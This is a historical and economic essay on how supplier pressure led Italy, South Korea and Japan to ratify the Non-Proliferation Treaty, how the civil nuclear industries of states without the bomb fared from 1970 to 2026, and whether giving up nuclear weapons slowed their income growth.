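By then Japanese officials had begun to see a danger in staying out. In August 1974 the foreign ministry's United Nations bureau listed the arguments on both sides in a table, the *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974). Its main entries were as follows.

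| Issue | For ratifying | Against ratifying | Officials' note |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standing | Fewer nuclear-armed states would make war less likely, and ratifying would end suspicion of Japan | The treaty fixes American and Soviet superiority in place for a long time | All parties promise to negotiate on disarmament |
| Freedom to build a bomb | Building one is difficult and inadvisable, so the freedom is an illusion | Japan would lose its free hand | Japan could withdraw on three months' notice |
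| Inspections | Inspections under the treaty are simpler than the current ones | Inspectors would leak industrial secrets and hinder the industry | Almost all of Japan's nuclear material is already under IAEA safeguards |
| Nuclear fuel | Membership would help to secure a stable supply | Japan has no need to worry about fuel even outside the treaty | Washington has the right to end its enrichment contracts |

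The officials attributed the argument about secure fuel to the nuclear industry, which had been very worried about inspections seven years earlier. The main objections on secrets and fuel came from Professor Reikichi Nozawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Better inspection terms presumably explain some of the industry's change of mind. Japan's supply agreements with other countries also required inspections whether or not it joined the treaty. If inspections under the treaty were simpler, as the officials believed, joining would reduce the burden.

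The industry's other reason, according to the note on enrichment contracts, was that Washington could cut off its fuel. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States. Since 1971, American contracts with foreign customers had allowed Washington to end deliveries unilaterally if they conflicted with American obligations under the treaty. A side letter confirmed that this applied to Japan.

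The clause was not quite a threat to cut off non-members, because the relevant American obligation was to supply fuel only under safeguards, which Japan already had. Nozawa could therefore argue that the fuel supply was secure. But the United States would decide whether a delivery was compatible with the treaty, and a Japanese utility planning decades of nuclear power had no control over that decision. By January 1975 the Japanese Foreign Ministry was arguing that Japan needed to join to remove this source of instability, and that the disadvantages of staying outside might increase.

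### Supply threats after India's test

India had made the plutonium for its device in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test embarrassed the Canadian government and led Washington to drop Nixon's hands-off policy. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses declassified telegrams and minutes to trace how the two governments responded. On 23 May, five days after the explosion, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, ordered a review of American policy on the treaty. Kissinger doubted that pressing other countries to ratify would achieve anything. At a meeting in August, officials argued that pressure might persuade countries already close to a decision, and Fred Iklé, who now headed the American disarmament agency, named Japan and Italy. One way to press them was to make deliveries of nuclear material or technical cooperation depend on joining the treaty.

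#### Italy

The Euratom agreement of 1973 had cleared the way for Italy to ratify, but India's test strengthened the Italians who wanted to keep a nuclear option. Gaja, by then the foreign ministry's top official, and a colleague, Roberto Ducci, tried to delay ratification. Ducci pointed out that the United States still supplied countries outside the treaty.

American officials tried to make Italy less sure of this. Italy's state power company was seeking American credit for four nuclear power stations, which the oil crisis had made more urgent. In January 1975 Iklé warned an Italian diplomat that cooperation and credit might meet opposition in Congress if Italy did not ratify. Canada was blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March. The Italians asked to buy Canadian uranium, and his delegation promised no more than to consider the request seriously once Italy had ratified.

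The Euratom safeguards agreement applied to a country only while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and without the agreement Italy could fail to meet the inspection terms on which it bought fuel. Italy asked for a waiver but was told that the agreement would not take effect for anyone until every member concerned, including Italy, had joined the treaty. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy became a party on 2 May together with West Germany and the Benelux countries.

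Prime Minister Aldo Moro told Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that the country's Western uranium suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". This is better evidence than a public statement, in which a politician might blame foreigners for an unpopular decision, because Moro was writing to his own diplomat. The foreign minister gave a similar reason. The evidence that supply threats mattered to Italy is therefore strong, but Italy might have ratified without them, since it had been moving towards ratification before India's test interrupted the process.

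#### South Korea

South Korea had signed the treaty but was secretly planning a weapon. It was also buying a Canadian CANDU reactor, which runs on natural uranium, and wanted a research reactor. On 19 December 1974 the Canadian cabinet made ratification a condition of the sale, and on 6 January 1975 the foreign minister told Seoul so in a letter. South Korea's mission to the IAEA had previously met mentions of the treaty with "little more than blank stare", according to an American ambassador. Within weeks it was asking about safeguards. South Korean ministers agreed on 23 January to recommend ratification, and by 26 February a Canadian diplomat had learned in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify.

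Earlier historians credited the United States because a senator introduced a resolution on 7 March to hold up an American loan for another South Korean reactor, and South Korea ratified on 23 April. O'Mahoney shows that Park had made the decision before the resolution. Still, one of the studies O'Mahoney cites argues that the South Korean government believed American worries lay behind the Canadian letter, so fear of the United States may have partly influenced the decision. The weapons programme continued after ratification until December 1976, so Park's government may have accepted inspections to get its reactors without yet intending to give up the bomb.

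#### Japan

In January 1972 Nixon secretly told Prime Minister Eisaku Satō that Japan might take its time over ratification and "thus keep any potential enemy concerned". Kissinger told Satō in 1973 that this was still American policy. Word of the advice spread, and Japanese opponents of the treaty argued that the United States did not really want Japan to join. They found more support for this argument in June 1974, when Washington announced plans to sell reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had joined the treaty.

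American officials then had to undo this impression. President Gerald Ford and Kissinger assured the Japanese government that they wanted it to ratify, and the United States demanded stricter safeguards from Egypt and Israel. In September 1975 Kissinger told Tokyo that ratification would simplify exports of certain nuclear materials and equipment. The main exporting countries met in London that November to coordinate their rules, which alarmed Japanese industry further. During the parliamentary debate, a government representative said that if Japan did not ratify, tighter restrictions on non-members would harm its nuclear power.

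Some of this pressure came too late to explain the government's decision. Miki, who had become prime minister in December 1974, announced in January 1975 that he was determined to ratify the treaty, and sent it to parliament in April. Kissinger's message and the London meeting could only have helped to get it through. Takeda also shows that the governing party's strongest opponents of the treaty cared more about defence than fuel. Party leaders expected that a joint statement reaffirming the American alliance would settle much of the opposition. O'Mahoney accepts that the threats were not the only consideration, but treats fuel as Japan's main concern. This explanation fits the foreign ministry and the industry better than it fits the politicians whose votes delayed ratification until June 1976.

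### The dispute over the grand bargain

Diplomats often describe the treaty as a "grand bargain" in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civil nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament, or both. If the bargain was real, the nuclear powers may have kept the economic cost of joining low as part of their side of it.

Two studies count against the idea that nuclear technology was part of the exchange. The political scientist Dane Swango searched the diplomatic record for evidence that negotiators shared an understanding that nuclear aid would be the reward for renouncing nuclear weapons. Swango concluded, as quoted by O'Mahoney, that "no such understanding existed", and that the United States was unwilling to use fuel supplies to force anyone to join. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed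 between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers mostly helped their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. Membership of the treaty either made no difference to a country's chance of an agreement or reduced it.

O'Mahoney replies that suppliers did link nuclear trade with Italy, Japan and South Korea to treaty membership, and that Fuhrmann's method could miss this. Because the threatened countries ratified, nobody had to carry out the threats. Suppose ten countries outside the treaty depend on foreign fuel. Suppliers threaten to cut off five of them, which join and keep their fuel. The suppliers value the other five too much as partners to threaten them, so those five stay out and also keep their fuel. A comparison of members with non-members would show no difference in supply, even though the threats had led five countries to join. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF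 roundtable described the same problem with measuring the effect of sanctions, because leaders anticipate them.

Fuhrmann's result is compatible with effective threats, but three countries are too few to establish how common such threats were. The American offers to Egypt and Israel fit Fuhrmann's account of suppliers courting strategic partners whether or not they had joined the treaty.

Much of the disagreement also arises because the studies cover different periods. Swango wrote about the negotiations of the 1960s, and the treaty's text supports Swango's conclusion, since it left out the ban on sales to non-members that Japan had proposed. O'Mahoney's evidence begins in 1974. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) likewise finds that most major suppliers attached non-proliferation conditions to their help after India's 1974 test, and that the offer of technology helped persuade states to join.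 Fuhrmann's average covers half a century, including many years when suppliers attached no such condition. The exchange of technology for membership seems to have been weak in 1968 and much stronger by 1975.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the bargain with coercion. In their model, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to force some states to comply, which was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily. Neither superpower wanted to restrain its own allies while the other let its allies get nuclear weapons. The theory explains why two enemies worked together on the treaty, but not why Canada, which was not a superpower and had no nuclear weapons, did so much of the coercing in 1975. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, summarises another objection, from the historian Leopoldo Nuti. He thought the theory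 neglected the wider Cold War, in which both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and wanted to stabilise Europe, above all by settling the question of a West German bomb.

Alliances may explain the holdouts' decisions to join better than trade does. In December 1966 Japanese officials reasoned that building a bomb would signal distrust of the American nuclear umbrella and weaken the alliance. Japan's indispensable conditions for joining at that time were that the United States could still bring nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency and consult Tokyo about them, neither of which concerned the civil nuclear industry. Gibbons (2022), in *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, considers American diplomacy decisive in Japan and finds that domestic economic politics fits only aspects of the case. The umbrella made it tolerable to give up nuclear weapons, but West Germany,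 Italy, Japan and South Korea were all under it throughout these years, so it cannot by itself explain why they ratified when they did.

### Whether low cost was the premise

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, offers a simple way to separate a low cost of joining from a high cost of staying out. The model treats the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. Call *z* the loss a state suffers if it has no bomb and its rival does, *c* the cost of building a bomb, *a* the value of whatever the nuclear powers offer in return for joining, and *d* the harm they threaten if it stays out. A state with an armed rival gets *a − z* by joining and *−c − d* by refusing, so it joins when

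*a + d ≥ z − c*

Rewards and threats can therefore substitute for each other. Suppose *z − c* is 6. An offer worth 6 with no threat persuades the state to join and leaves it as well off as it would be without the treaty. An offer worth 1 and a threat worth 5 also persuade it, but leave it 5 worse off than it would be without the treaty. We can't tell which happened from the fact that the state joined, so a long list of members is not evidence that the treaty did them little harm.

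Verdier's *z* measures security rather than income, but the same reasoning applies to the economic terms. The model agreement raised *a* by making inspections less burdensome, and the supply threats of 1974 and 1975 raised *d*. Both happened after the holdouts had signed. If they had signed because they expected little economic harm, they should have held that belief by early 1970, when Japan became the last of them to sign. Instead, the Japanese government warned that before ratifying it would consider whether its inspection terms were substantially worse than those of other parties, especially the Euratom countries. The governing party had agreed to sign on condition that the treaty be carefully reviewed before ratification. Signing early also had a tactical advantage, because a country that waited until the treaty was in force would have to sign and ratify in one step.

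The treaty's light burden on Japan and the Euratom countries was therefore a result of their bargaining, at least for inspections and civil industry. Better terms came closest to being enough in West Germany, whose parliament voted before the supply threats began, although Brandt's main reason for joining was détente. Italy had the same inspection terms but hesitated until its uranium supply was at risk. South Korea appears to have sought no special terms, and it joined because Canada would not otherwise sell it a reactor.

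The broader claim that these countries lost little growth or technology by having no bomb was made later. The Japanese officials who weighed ratification in 1974 and 1975 compared fuel supplies and inspection rules. They did not estimate what an arsenal might have done for the economy, because they considered the freedom to build one an illusion.

The threats worked because the holdouts depended on a few foreign suppliers. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, and the oil crisis had just made nuclear power more valuable to countries that imported their energy. Japan could have worried much less about Kissinger's hints about exports if it had enriched its own uranium.

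## 1970 to today: the nuclear industries of states without the bomb

If giving up nuclear weapons set a country's technology back, its nuclear industry should have suffered first, as West German politicians predicted in 1967.

### Urenco

In the first week of March 1970, as the treaty took effect, West Germany agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium through a joint venture called Urenco. West Germany also started up a pilot plutonium plant that year. Goldschmidt took both steps as signs of how broadly the West German government read Article IV. West Germany's 1954 pledge had covered uranium enriched above 2.1 per cent, and most power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, but none of the allies that had received the pledge objected.

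Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. The American and French weapons programmes had relied on gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through many porous barriers and uses roughly fifty times as much electricity for the same enrichment. Because of that experience, both countries invested heavily in diffusion for their civil industries. It became the more expensive method, and both eventually had to abandon it. France replaced its civil plant with centrifuges from a company that Urenco half owned, and the last American diffusion plant closed in 2013.

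But the centrifuge came partly from weapons research. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union after the Second World War and rebuilt the design in the West after his release. This spin-off benefited countries that had not paid for the research. Pakistan likewise benefited from Urenco's work in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home for the country's bomb programme.

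Urenco now has about 30 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, second only to Russia. As of 2025, its New Mexico plant was the only large commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States. The US government is trying to rebuild its own position in enrichment, with an investment that an American official put at about $3 billion (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

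### West German reactors and the agreement with Brazil

West Germany's two main electrical firms, Siemens and AEG, learned to build reactors under American licences and merged their reactor businesses into Kraftwerk Union in 1969. Siemens and the new company sold reactors to the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain, Argentina and Iran. The 1979 revolution stopped work in Iran, and Russia later finished the first unit.

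Their largest deal was with Brazil, which was then outside the treaty. In June 1975 the two governments agreed on up to eight reactors of about 1,300 megawatts each, two of them firm orders. West Germany would also help Brizil prospect for and enrich uranium, make fuel, and reprocess spent fuel on a pilot scale. The press estimated the deal's value at $4 billion or more. Because West Germany could not sell centrifuges without its Urenco partners' consent, it offered the jet nozzle, a West German process that blows uranium gas around a tight curve to separate the isotopes. This process needed even more electricity than diffusion.

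The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor. But the United States had stopped accepting new enrichment orders in 1974, and it would not let American firms sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. West Germany was willing to sell both. In this case the state without nuclear weapons had the commercial advantage because it restricted exports less. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration pressed West Germany to cancel its deal with Brazil. West Germany refused, but that June it promised not to license further exports of reprocessing plants.

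Only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, has produced power. It entered commercial operation in 2001, and Angra 3 is still unfinished. The jet nozzle never became a commercial process, and Brazil now enriches uranium with centrifuges that its navy developed. Brazil's debt crisis and weaker demand for electricity probably did more to shrink the programme than American objections did.

### South Korea becomes an exporter

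South Korea's first power reactor, Kori 1, entered service in 1978. Westinghouse supplied it ready-made, and Korean firms had little part in the design. In 1987 South Korea ordered two more from another American company, Combustion Engineering, on condition that the company transfer its designs and train Korean engineers. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so Combustion Engineering had good reason to accept. Korean engineers developed the design into the APR1400, a 1,400-megawatt reactor.

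In December 2009 a consortium led by South Korea's state power company, KEPCO, won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, beating a French group that included some of the world's most experienced nuclear firms. The four reactors now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. In June 2025 KEPCO's nuclear subsidiary, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, signed a contract worth roughly $18 billion for two reactors in the Czech Republic, having beaten the French state utility EDF.

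These sales do not prove that the business is very profitable. The subsidiary took KEPCO to arbitration in 2025 over about $1 billion of extra costs at Barakah. Korean exporters still depend on American designs. Westinghouse acquired Combustion Engineering's reactor technology in 2000 and argued that South Korea could not export the APR1400 without its permission. Westinghouse and the Korean companies settled that dispute in January 2025.

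The settlement affects a plan for South Korea to help build reactors in the United States. On 30 September 2026 the two governments announced a $120 billion framework for six Westinghouse reactors and two APR1400s (World Nuclear News, *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units*, 2026). Westinghouse would waive its rights under the settlement once, in return for licence fees, services and fuel contracts worth about $2 billion for each Korean reactor. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026) reports that South Korea would finance the plan and that the framework is non-binding. The governments have not yet named sites.

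The payments to Westinghouse are a cost of having started with someone else's design, not of giving up the bomb. Westinghouse is also no longer American-owned. Toshiba of Japan bought control of it in 2006, and two Canadian firms own it now.

Nuclear power's share of each country's electricity does not suggest a handicap either. The figures below are approximate because national statistics count electricity in slightly different ways.

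| Country | Nuclear-weapon state | Reactors, 2010 | Share of electricity, 2010 | Share of electricity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | 58 | 74% | 67% |
| South Korea | No | 21 | 32% | 32% |
| Japan | No | 54 | 29% | 9% |
| Germany | No | 17 | 22% | 0% |
| United States | Yes | 104 | 20% | 18% |
| Britain | Yes | 19 | 16% | 14% |
| Brazil | No | 2 | 3% | 2% |

In 2010 Japan, South Korea and Germany all relied on nuclear power more than Britain or the United States did. This is weak evidence about their technology, since countries with little oil and gas had more reason to build reactors. But if going without the bomb had seriously handicapped their nuclear industries, such large programmes should have been difficult. The later declines in Japan and Germany had domestic causes. Japan shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and had restarted 14 of the remaining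 33 by the end of 2025. Germany chose to phase out nuclear power and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. South Korea now operates 26 reactors.

### Stricter rules for fuel plants

Governments without nuclear weapons had much more trouble with enrichment and reprocessing. After India's 1974 test, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their guidelines in 1978. The guidelines require safeguards on exports and ask suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany, Japan and Canada were among the seven, so exporters wrote the rules, whether or not they had nuclear weapons. The group now has 48 members.

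The group's later decisions also weakened the link between good behaviour and access to nuclear supplies. In 1992 it began requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, as NPT members without nuclear weapons already did. In 2008 it exempted India from this requirement, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear activities under safeguards before they could buy American reactors or fuel. It also required the president to seek stronger American control, in new and existing agreements, over what customers did with their purchases. Under these agreements, known as 123 agreements after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, a customer needs American consent to reprocess fuel that came from the United States or that has been through an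 American-supplied reactor.

The requirement for American consent is powerful because a country cannot easily separate its American fuel from the rest of its nuclear industry. The NPT allows its members to reprocess fuel, but a member that bought American fuel may therefore have given up that freedom in a separate contract.

### Why Japan kept reprocessing and South Korea did not

Japan and South Korea bought reprocessing technology from a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. Japan's pilot plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, could handle about 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year and was ready to start in 1977. In April of that year, President Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing at home and discourage it abroad. Japan's agreement with the United States let it reprocess American fuel only after both governments agreed that safeguards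 would be effective, so Washington could keep the finished plant idle.

The Japanese government objected that it had joined the treaty the year before partly to secure its nuclear industry. The two sides compromised in September. Japan could process up to 99 tonnes over two years, but it would postpone a plant for turning the plutonium into a form suitable for fuel and take part in an international study of safer fuel cycles. A new agreement in 1988 gave Japan advance consent for its reprocessing programme, so it no longer had to ask each time. That agreement renewed automatically in 2018.

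South Korea agreed to buy a pilot plant from the French company in 1975, but cancelled the purchase under American pressure in January 1976, before construction began. The United States could threaten the loans and fuel for South Korea's reactors, as well as the alliance between the two countries.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that South Korea had a secret weapons programme and Japan did not. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) finds that safeguards violations continued in South Korea into the early 1980s, well after the country had ratified the treaty. American suspicion was therefore reasonable, and the refusal was partly a penalty for trying to build a weapon.

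Suspicion only partly explains why Washington pressed South Korea harder than Japan, because American officials also worried about Japan's plutonium. Lanoszka argues that the early state of South Korea's programme made it an easy target when Washington wanted to show its commitment to non-proliferation. President Gerald Ford's administration did not push Japan for clear non-proliferation pledges as hard as it could have, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. Timing also helped Japan, because Carter was asking it to give up a plant it had already paid for, while South Korea had only a contract to cancel.

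In 1992 the two Koreas also promised each other not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Although North Korea broke it, the promise gave the United States another reason to refuse South Korea permission to enrich or reprocess. North Korea was building a bomb, and American diplomats hoped to persuade it to stop.

### What the refusal cost South Korea

Reprocessing has turned out to be a poor investment. It appealed in the 1970s because uranium might become scarce and new reactors, called fast breeders, were expected to run on plutonium and make more of it. But uranium remained plentiful, and breeders proved expensive and unreliable. No company has reprocessed commercial fuel in the United States since 1972, and Britain closed its last two plants in 2018 and 2022.

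Japan kept the right to reprocess spent fuel and has spent heavily on using it. Construction of a full-sized reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, began in 1993. The owner has postponed its completion more than two dozen times, and the construction cost has risen from an early estimate of ¥760 billion to about ¥3 trillion. Japan also has a stockpile of about 44 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, because it has too few reactors that can burn it. If South Korea had followed the same path, it would probably have lost money.

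South Korean supporters of reprocessing now base their case on waste. The storage pools at some of the country's power stations could fill up from around 2030. South Korean researchers favour pyroprocessing, which separates spent fuel in molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. It could reduce the amount of long-lived waste, but it has not been used commercially for power-reactor fuel, and the country would still need somewhere to bury what remained. Japan has not found a permanent site either, despite decades of reprocessing.

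The case for enrichment is stronger, since nearly all of South Korea's reactors use enriched uranium and the country imports all of it. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 130,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment, each year, so South Korea's roughly 26,000 megawatts need about 3.4 million. At $200 a unit, a fairly high price, that would cost nearly $700 million a year, or less than 0.04 per cent of a GDP of about $1.9 trillion. A domestic plant that cut that bill by a fifth would save less than 0.01 per cent of GDP, and a small new plant might not cut it at all.

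Security of supply matters more than price. Reactors refuel only about every 18 months and utilities keep stocks, so a cut-off would take time to have an effect. Still, South Korea gets almost a third of its electricity from nuclear power, and Russia has been one of its main enrichment suppliers. The country can reduce the risk of a cut-off by buying elsewhere. In September 2026 its nuclear company signed a letter of intent with the French firm Orano for long-term cooperation on enrichment (World Nuclear News, *Orano, KHNP expand cooperation in uranium enrichment*, 2026).

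### The talks with Washington in 2025 and 2026

South Korea has tried for years to loosen the American restrictions. Kim (2026) reports in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* that South Korea asked for advance consent to enrich and reprocess when the two countries revised their nuclear agreement in 2015, but did not get it. The revised agreement did set up a commission that could consider such requests later.

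South Korea's prospects improved in October 2025, when President Donald Trump met President Lee Jae Myung and approved a South Korean plan for nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint fact sheet the next month, the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026, according to Park's *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (2026). The governments had planned a second round for July but had set no date by late that month, when the South Korean foreign minister urged his American counterpart to move faster, according to IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026).

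On 22 July, the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that might eventually allow enrichment there, after a two-year feasibility study. Trump put the deal in doubt the next day by requiring Saudi Arabia to normalise relations with Israel first. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that the deal strengthened South Korea's case. Kim points out that since 2004 South Korea, unlike Saudi Arabia, has accepted an additional IAEA protocol that gives inspectors wider access at short notice. But Kim expects members of Congress who fear an arms race in the Middle East to have similar fears about north-east Asia.

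Nuclear cooperation has also become tied to trade. In September, disagreements over reactor designs and a pyroprocessing project delayed South Korea's investment deal with the United States, and the South Korean news site Newsway (2026) reported that Washington wanted to link the reprocessing project to Korean investment. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reported that delays in investment were in turn holding back nuclear cooperation. South Korea may therefore end up making concessions unrelated to nuclear power in exchange for American consent. Such concessions would be a real disadvantage of dependence, but they would not appear in the nuclear industry's accounts.

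By late November 2026 South Korea still had no general right to enrich or reprocess. According to Park, an American official told reporters in October that Korean companies were almost indispensable to expanding nuclear power in the United States, but that enrichment and reprocessing would need further talks. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the news agency Newspim (2026) reported predictions that this would make wider rights harder to obtain.

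The submarines face a similar problem. The treaty does not forbid naval reactors, but 123 agreements cover only peaceful uses, so Seoul wants a separate military arrangement. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the governments had held only one vice-ministerial consultation and that South Korea had not secured the fuel. France has been more willing to discuss civil nuclear work, and in November it agreed to extend its cooperation with South Korea to the whole fuel cycle, according to *Korea, France team up on SMRs* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). The United States still keeps its consent rights over American fuel.

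### Civil equality and the wider economy

The promise of civil equality held for reactors, and West German and South Korean firms competed with American and French ones and sometimes won. It held for only some countries when it came to fuel plants. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan enrich uranium, and Japan may also reprocess spent fuel. South Korea has the same legal status under the treaty but may do neither without American consent. The countries that kept these freedoms had mostly built plants or developed the technology before suppliers tightened their rules in the mid-1970s. South Korea started later and had given the United States good reason to distrust it.

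Japan's experience after Fukushima suggests how much limits on a nuclear industry could matter to a whole economy. By September 2013 all of Japan's reactors were offline. The government estimated the extra cost of imported fuel at about ¥3.6 trillion for that fiscal year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of GDP. The estimate leaves out some wider effects, such as those of higher electricity prices on industry, and fuel was unusually expensive at the time. But Japan had lost almost an entire nuclear power sector, which had supplied nearly 30 per cent of its electricity, while South Korea lost only the right to make and recycle its own fuel and kept its reactors running on fuel from abroad.

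Nuclear exports were too small to make much economic difference. South Korea's Barakah contract was worth about $2 billion a year over ten years, while the country's total exports in 2009 were about $360 billion. Even if restrictions had prevented a second contract of that size, the lost sales would have been around half a per cent of exports, and the lost profit far less.

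## 1950 to today: growth in Japan, West Germany, South Korea and Brazil

The losses in the nuclear industry were small, but giving up the bomb could also have held back other industries, such as electronics or machine tools. If it held them back a lot, income per person in the states that gave up the bomb should have fallen behind.

### Income per person since 1950

The Maddison Project Database, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison, is the usual source for comparing incomes over long periods. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) presents the latest release, which runs to 2022. The website Brilliant Maps lists the database's figures by decade up to 2020. These figures are in dollars at 2011 prices, adjusted for differences in living costs between countries.

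To find the average annual growth rate *g* over *n* years, divide income at the end (*Y₁*) by income at the start (*Y₀*), take the *n*th root and subtract one:

*g = (Y₁ / Y₀)^(1/n) − 1*

South Korea's income per person rose from $2,975 in 1970 to $13,874 in 1990. This 4.66-fold increase over 20 years is equivalent to compound growth of 8.0 per cent a year. The other growth rates below are calculated the same way.

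| Country | First nuclear test | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 | 2020 | Growth 1950–70 | Growth 1970–90 | Growth 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | $3,062 | $15,484 | $29,949 | $36,827 | 8.4% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Germany (east and west) | None | $6,186 | $17,277 | $25,391 | $44,996 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| South Korea | None | $998 | $2,975 | $13,874 | $38,607 | 5.6% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
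| Brazil | None | $2,236 | $4,635 | $7,842 | $13,686 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Italy | None | $5,582 | $15,492 | $26,003 | $32,385 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Canada | None | $11,622 | $19,207 | $30,082 | $42,494 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Sweden | None | $10,742 | $20,269 | $28,068 | $44,128 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| United States | 1945 | $15,240 | $23,958 | $36,982 | $54,379 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | $4,529 | $8,886 | $10,989 | $18,851 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
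| Britain | 1952 | $11,061 | $17,162 | $26,189 | $34,651 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| France | 1960 | $8,266 | $18,187 | $28,129 | $35,914 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| China | 1964 | $799 | $1,398 | $2,982 | $17,226 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| India | 1974 | $987 | $1,384 | $2,087 | $6,731 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Pakistan | 1998 | $1,025 | $1,517 | $2,531 | $5,243 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The Soviet figure for 2020 covers all the territory of the former Soviet Union. Russia alone had an income of $24,625 per person that year.

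The last column is the least reliable because the pandemic reduced output in 2020, much more in some countries than in others. Ending the period in 2016, where an older table by Bolt and van Zanden stops, raises British growth since 1990 from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent a year, but Japanese growth only from 0.7 to 0.9.

The growth figures after 1990 also have a problem with prices. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the database compares countries at 1990 prices up to 1990 and at 2011 prices from 2011. To join the two, Bolt and van Zanden added a fixed correction to each country's growth in the years between. The correction is large for Germany, whose own national accounts put growth since 1990 at a little over 1 per cent a year rather than 1.9. The columns up to 1990 avoid this problem and also cover the decades in which West Germany, Japan and South Korea joined the treaty.

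West Germany has no row of its own because the database counts everyone living within Germany's present borders, including East Germans from 1950 onwards. Maddison's separate estimates for West Germany put its income about a tenth above the combined figure in both 1950 and 1973, so its growth between those years was almost the same as the combined rate. By 1990 the East German economy was collapsing. East Germany had about a fifth of the population, and if its people earned about a third as much as West Germans, West German income was about 15 per cent above the combined figure, or roughly $29,000. On that estimate, West Germany grew by about 2.2 per cent a year from 1970 to 1990, compared with the table's 1.9 per cent for Germany as a whole.

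### Why the poorer countries grew faster

In the table, Japan, Germany and Italy all grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970, while the United States and Britain grew by little more than 2 per cent. Catch-up growth explains part of this gap, because the fast growers were much poorer to begin with, so the table alone does not show that nuclear weapons are bad for growth. A poorer country can copy methods from richer ones and move workers from small farms into factories, where they produce far more. The leading country has already done most of this and has to wait for new inventions.

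Western Europe gives a rough idea of how much catch-up contributed to growth. Among the thirteen Western European countries, excluding Germany, that had more than a million people and no nuclear weapons, a country with half the 1950 income of another grew about 1.2 percentage points faster on average from 1950 to 1970. A straight line fitted to growth and the logarithm of 1950 income explains about two-thirds of the variation in growth between these countries.

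The same line gives expected growth rates for countries that were not used to fit it. It predicts 3.7 per cent a year for France, which actually grew by 4.0 per cent while building and testing its first bombs. It predicts 3.2 per cent for Britain, which grew by 2.2 per cent, and 4.2 per cent for Germany, which grew by 5.3 per cent. Germany therefore grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than Britain, of which catch-up explains about 1 point and leaves 2 unexplained. Germany grew 1.25 points faster than France, and catch-up leaves about 0.7 points of that gap unexplained.

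The remainder is better explained by postwar rebuilding than by West Germany's renunciation of the bomb. Germany's income in 1950 was still 28 per cent below its 1940 level, although its engineers and much of its industrial equipment had survived the war. Repairing a railway or reopening a factory produces faster growth than building a new one. Britain's income had hardly changed over the same decade, so it had less to rebuild. British growth was disappointing by almost any comparison, but France also built a bomb and did not do as poorly. Canada, which never built one, also fell about half a point short of the line.

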